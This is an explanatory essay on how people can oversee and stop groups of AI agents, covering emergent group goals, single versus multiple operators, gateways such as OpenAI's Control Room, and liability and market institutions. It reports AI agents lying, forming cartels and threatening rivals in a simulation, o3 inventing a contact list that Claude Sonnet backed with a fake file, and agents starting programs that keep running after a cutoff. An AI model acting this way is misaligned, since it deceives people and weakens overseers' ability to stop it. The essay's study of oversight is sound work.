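Training that reduces one of these failures can make another worse. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a lead made them readier to defer to other agents. That deference is useful in a team, but it may also have helped the group behind the Hugging Face attack to form. Conversely, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both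 out of Opus 4.8's training.

### Abilities and goals that belong to the group

Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for cases where harmless systems, once combined, have capabilities or goals of a different kind from those they have individually. They treat it as a risk factor that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

A group of agents can have capabilities that none of them has alone. Suppose one agent publishes summaries of medical cases that give each patient's age and town, and another publishes the dates of operations at local hospitals. Neither source identifies anyone, but a third agent that reads both may be able to work out who a patient is. Testing each agent individually for leaks of personal data would miss this. The simplest remedy is to keep the two sources apart.

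It is harder to say when a group has a goal. The two sellers act as if they shared the goal of keeping the price at $10, but each is only protecting its own profit. Nobody compares their overall result with a goal and sends out orders, as someone does for the crew of Ismael's ship. The agents on OpenAI's message board came closer to having a group goal, because some collected results from the others and assigned work towards a common aim.

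If one agent collects the results and assigns the work, an overseer can read the goal in its messages and may be able to stop the group by stopping that agent. The two sellers have no such agent, so the overseer has to change the conditions they respond to, for example by limiting how often they can change their prices.

Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model working alone. This is a good reason to test whole groups, but it doesn't show that the organisations had goals of their own. Each agent may have seen too little of the situation to recognise the harm.

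### One operator or several

How much an overseer can do depends heavily on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation runs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where no authority covers everyone. The table compares these three settings on four questions. An "operator" is an organisation that runs agents.

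| | One operator | Several operators with shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The operator | The operators together, or a platform they all use | Nobody for the whole, though some operators may adopt voluntary standards |
| Who can see the interactions? | The operator, if it keeps good records | Each operator sees its own side, and the platform sees what passes through it | Each operator sees its own side |
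| Who can stop the system? | The operator | Each operator can stop its own agents, and a platform can suspend any of them | Nobody, though each operator can withdraw its own agents |
| Who answers for harm? | The operator | Whoever the agreement makes liable, if the records show whose agent did what | Often unclear, because nobody may be able to trace an agent to its owner |

For oversight, the number of agents matters less than the number of operators. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November all belonged to Anthropic, which could have stopped every one of them. If one company runs a buyer's agent and another runs the seller's, neither company can stop both.

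An operator may also wrongly assume that it controls every agent in the system. For example, a company may design a customer-service agent to talk to people, but a customer may send an AI agent to make a complaint. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't control and has never tested.

#### When one organisation is in charge

An operator with authority over every agent may still be unable to find out what went wrong. The records may be incomplete, or too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Reid and colleagues add that there may be no decisive step. Each of the 40 purchasing agents made a reasonable decision, so better records would explain the mistake without identifying a culprit. The company can still decide beforehand which manager is responsible for all purchasing, which gives that manager a reason to limit total orders.

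Human reviewers also have limited time. Suppose the 40 agents each make 30 decisions an hour. A reviewer who spends a minute on each decision can examine 60 an hour, so reviewing all 1,200 would take 20 people. If software forwards only the riskiest 5%, one person can keep up, but with no time to spare. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise tired reviewers may start approving decisions without reading them.

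People who oversee AI agents need the power to stop mistakes as well as see them. In 2025, in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent had lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

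#### When several organisations share a system

Reid and colleagues use a coffee order to illustrate the problem of divided records. The buyer's agent sends a quantity of 18 and the date 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each company's records show its own agent acting correctly, and only somebody who compares the two sets of records can see the mistake.

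A shared agreement can define the terms and require each operator to keep signed records that the others can check. An operator can't later deny having made a record it signed, though the record may still be false. Stopping the agents may not undo the harm. A company that has sent money or confidential data to another can't take it back without the other's cooperation or a legal process.

Operators can solve such problems without a common owner. A flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and this is routine because both countries follow the same international rules. But those rules took decades to develop, and AI agents from different companies are already starting to interact.

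### Putting the plan and the stop in one place

One answer is to give every system a centre, so that the overseer has a single place to monitor the agents and intervene. The centre can be a lead agent, which can write down its plan for a person to read before the work begins. It can also be a gateway, which is software that every agent's requests have to pass through. A gateway doesn't plan anything, but it can record or refuse requests.

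A lead agent is the weaker safeguard, because its plan may not match what its helpers do. Helpers can also keep running after the lead has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend automatically shutting down helpers when their lead shuts down, and giving every helper a time limit in case the shutdown message fails. Helpers also tend to treat requests from other agents as authorised, so the software should check permission again at each important step.

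A second model that watches the lead may miss the same mistakes, even if it isn't a copy. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The obvious objection to a gateway is that everything depends on it. If it fails, either all the work stops or the agents continue and nobody can stop them. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system designed to make sure the work stops. According to its *Control Room*, the system tracks model jobs across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

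凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a job. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a job that should stop, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

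If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This rule covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. If the system were down 0.1% of the time, that research would lose about nine hours a year, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of being able to stop the research.

Stopping an agent automatically can sometimes make a problem worse. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at Telstra, an Australian telephone company, in which agents respond to network failures by moving important services to working equipment. Cutting off such an agent halfway through could prolong the failure. Systems like this need a safe state to return to, or a person ready to take over, before anyone relies on an automatic stop.

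The other objection is that a centre concentrates power. Whoever controls a gateway could stop a competitor's agents or charge others to use it, and an intruder who took it over could affect everybody. Companies limit such power among their staff by dividing duties, so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues think the same practice suits AI agents. For example, one group could stop jobs but not assign them, while another decides when they restart.

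This is a good reply when the gateway belongs to one company and covers only its own agents, but it is less convincing for a platform that thousands of companies depend on. A platform that can suspend sellers has a lot of power over them, even if it never tells them what to do. Sellers would want limits on when it may use that power and a way to appeal, so a centre for several operators needs institutions that provide both.

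### Institutions for agents with different owners

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) starts from the institutions that human markets rely on. People and companies have legal identities, so others can sue them, check their history and refuse to deal with them. AI agents mostly lack legal identities. The paper discusses registering each agent to a person or company legally accountable for it, keeping records of its conduct, and licensing agents that work in fields like law, finance and critical infrastructure.

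Liability can influence an operator before any harm happens, but this depends on a reliable system for identifying who operates each agent. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and a $30,000 safety test would reduce that chance to 1%. The test prevents $40,000 of damage on average, so an operator that expects to pay for all the damage will buy it. But if victims can trace the agent to its operator only half the time, the test saves the operator just $20,000 on average, and skipping it is cheaper.

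Hadfield and Koh also consider making agents legal persons, as companies are, so that people could sue an agent directly. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If the agent in the example had only $100,000 and its operator could lose no more than that, the test would save the operator $4,000 on average. An operator could avoid most of the cost of its agents' mistakes by giving them very little money.

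*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) argues more broadly for this approach. Chai compares correcting an AI system's behaviour case by case to running a city without property rights or traffic laws, where every transaction needs a police officer. Good institutions give people more reason to cooperate than to cheat, so the police can concentrate on unusual cases. People would still design the structure, set its parameters and monitor the results.

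Chai's proposal concerns competing modules inside a single AI system and may not transfer easily to agents with different owners. The designer of a single system decides which modules exist and what each may use, but an agent on the internet may be able to leave, return under a new name or move to a country with different rules.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) argues that general AI capability may first appear in groups of agents that individually fall short of it, and proposes controlled markets with records, reputations and oversight. Reid and colleagues cite this paper for the idea of using prices or quotas to protect a shared resource. In the purchasing example, a quota of one open order for each part would have prevented the other 39 orders without anyone judging them.

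#### Whether anyone can enforce the rules

Institutions work only if someone enforces them, and enforcement is harder with AI agents than with people. The threat of dismissal or a fine may not deter an agent, so penalties have to fall on its operator. But courts may hesitate to hold the operator responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems make people liable for actions they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an instruction as general as "go make $1 million" leaves an agent free to do many things its user would not expect. They conclude that new liability rules will probably be necessary.

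Reputation records also fail to deter agents that can start again under a new name. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Pei (2025) in which traders can manipulate their own records, and cooperation always breaks down among those that stay in the market for a long time. If records are permanent, one accidental breach could exclude a useful agent forever.

Licensing AI agents requires an examiner who can judge them. A regulator can test a finished car without knowing how the factory works, but Hadfield and Koh think that evaluating the most advanced AI models also requires information about their training, which developers keep secret. A government would therefore have to make developers share this information before it could run a serious licensing system.

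Speed is the other main difficulty. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the fall worse. No court or regulator could have reached a decision in that time. AI agents could bring similar speed to insurance or electricity markets.

People can write the rules slowly and let software enforce them quickly. A market can require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, or pause trading automatically when prices move too far. Stock exchanges already use such pauses. But software can enforce a pause only if trades pass through it, so a fast institution usually includes a gateway of some kind. Institutions don't have to come from a government. The fishers at Alanya enforced their own rota, but they could see each other's boats, and it is much harder to see what another company's agents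 are doing.

The choice between central control and institutions therefore depends mostly on whether one operator or several run the agents. A single operator can design its own system so that it can stop them, and has little reason to wait for new laws. When there are several operators, none can stop all the agents, and they can create that power only by agreeing on rules.

### Approving work or being able to stop it

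The fastest way to organise a team may not be the easiest to oversee. In the earlier example of twenty agents with 200 independent tasks, a task board finished in 115 minutes and a lead agent that handed out batches of ten finished in 120. Suppose a person has to approve every task before it starts. If reading the lead's plan takes five minutes, the team with a lead finishes in 125 minutes. With the board, there is no plan to read, so the person has to approve each task as an agent claims it. At a minute per task, the work takes 210 minutes, even if the person catches every duplicate claim.

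If the person needs only the power to stop the agents, the agents can still use the board and finish in 115 minutes. They choose their own tasks, the board records their claims, and a central system can refuse further output to any or all of them. Control Room works this way. It can stop a job without deciding what its agents do, so it is compatible with a lead agent, a peer team or a single agent.

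Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. If they misunderstand the goal and nobody notices for 40 minutes, they may have finished 80 tasks by then. That is tolerable if they were writing drafts that someone can delete, but not if they were sending emails to customers. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If ten of the 200 tasks involve such actions, approving them takes a person ten minutes, and the agents can do other tasks while they wait.

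The 35 seconds in OpenAI's account also start only at the decision to intervene. A faster stop alone would have made little difference to the message board in July, because the leaders who handle incidents didn't know it was growing. Noticing a problem among many agents is likely to take much longer than stopping them.

Refusing a model's requests may also fail to stop programs that agents have already started, because those programs no longer need the model. In Anthropic's test with a limited job queue, agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. An operator therefore also has to be able to shut down the machines that agents use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model and its programs can reach, among the company's other safeguards.

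Several operators would find it harder to stop together, even if each had a system as fast as OpenAI's. Suppose four companies' agents are buying so much electricity that the supply is at risk. The first company to pause its agents loses business to the other three, so each has a reason to wait. The companies could agree to let the grid operator pause all four companies' agents at once. The agreement would also have to settle who can lift the pause and who compensates the companies for a false alarm.
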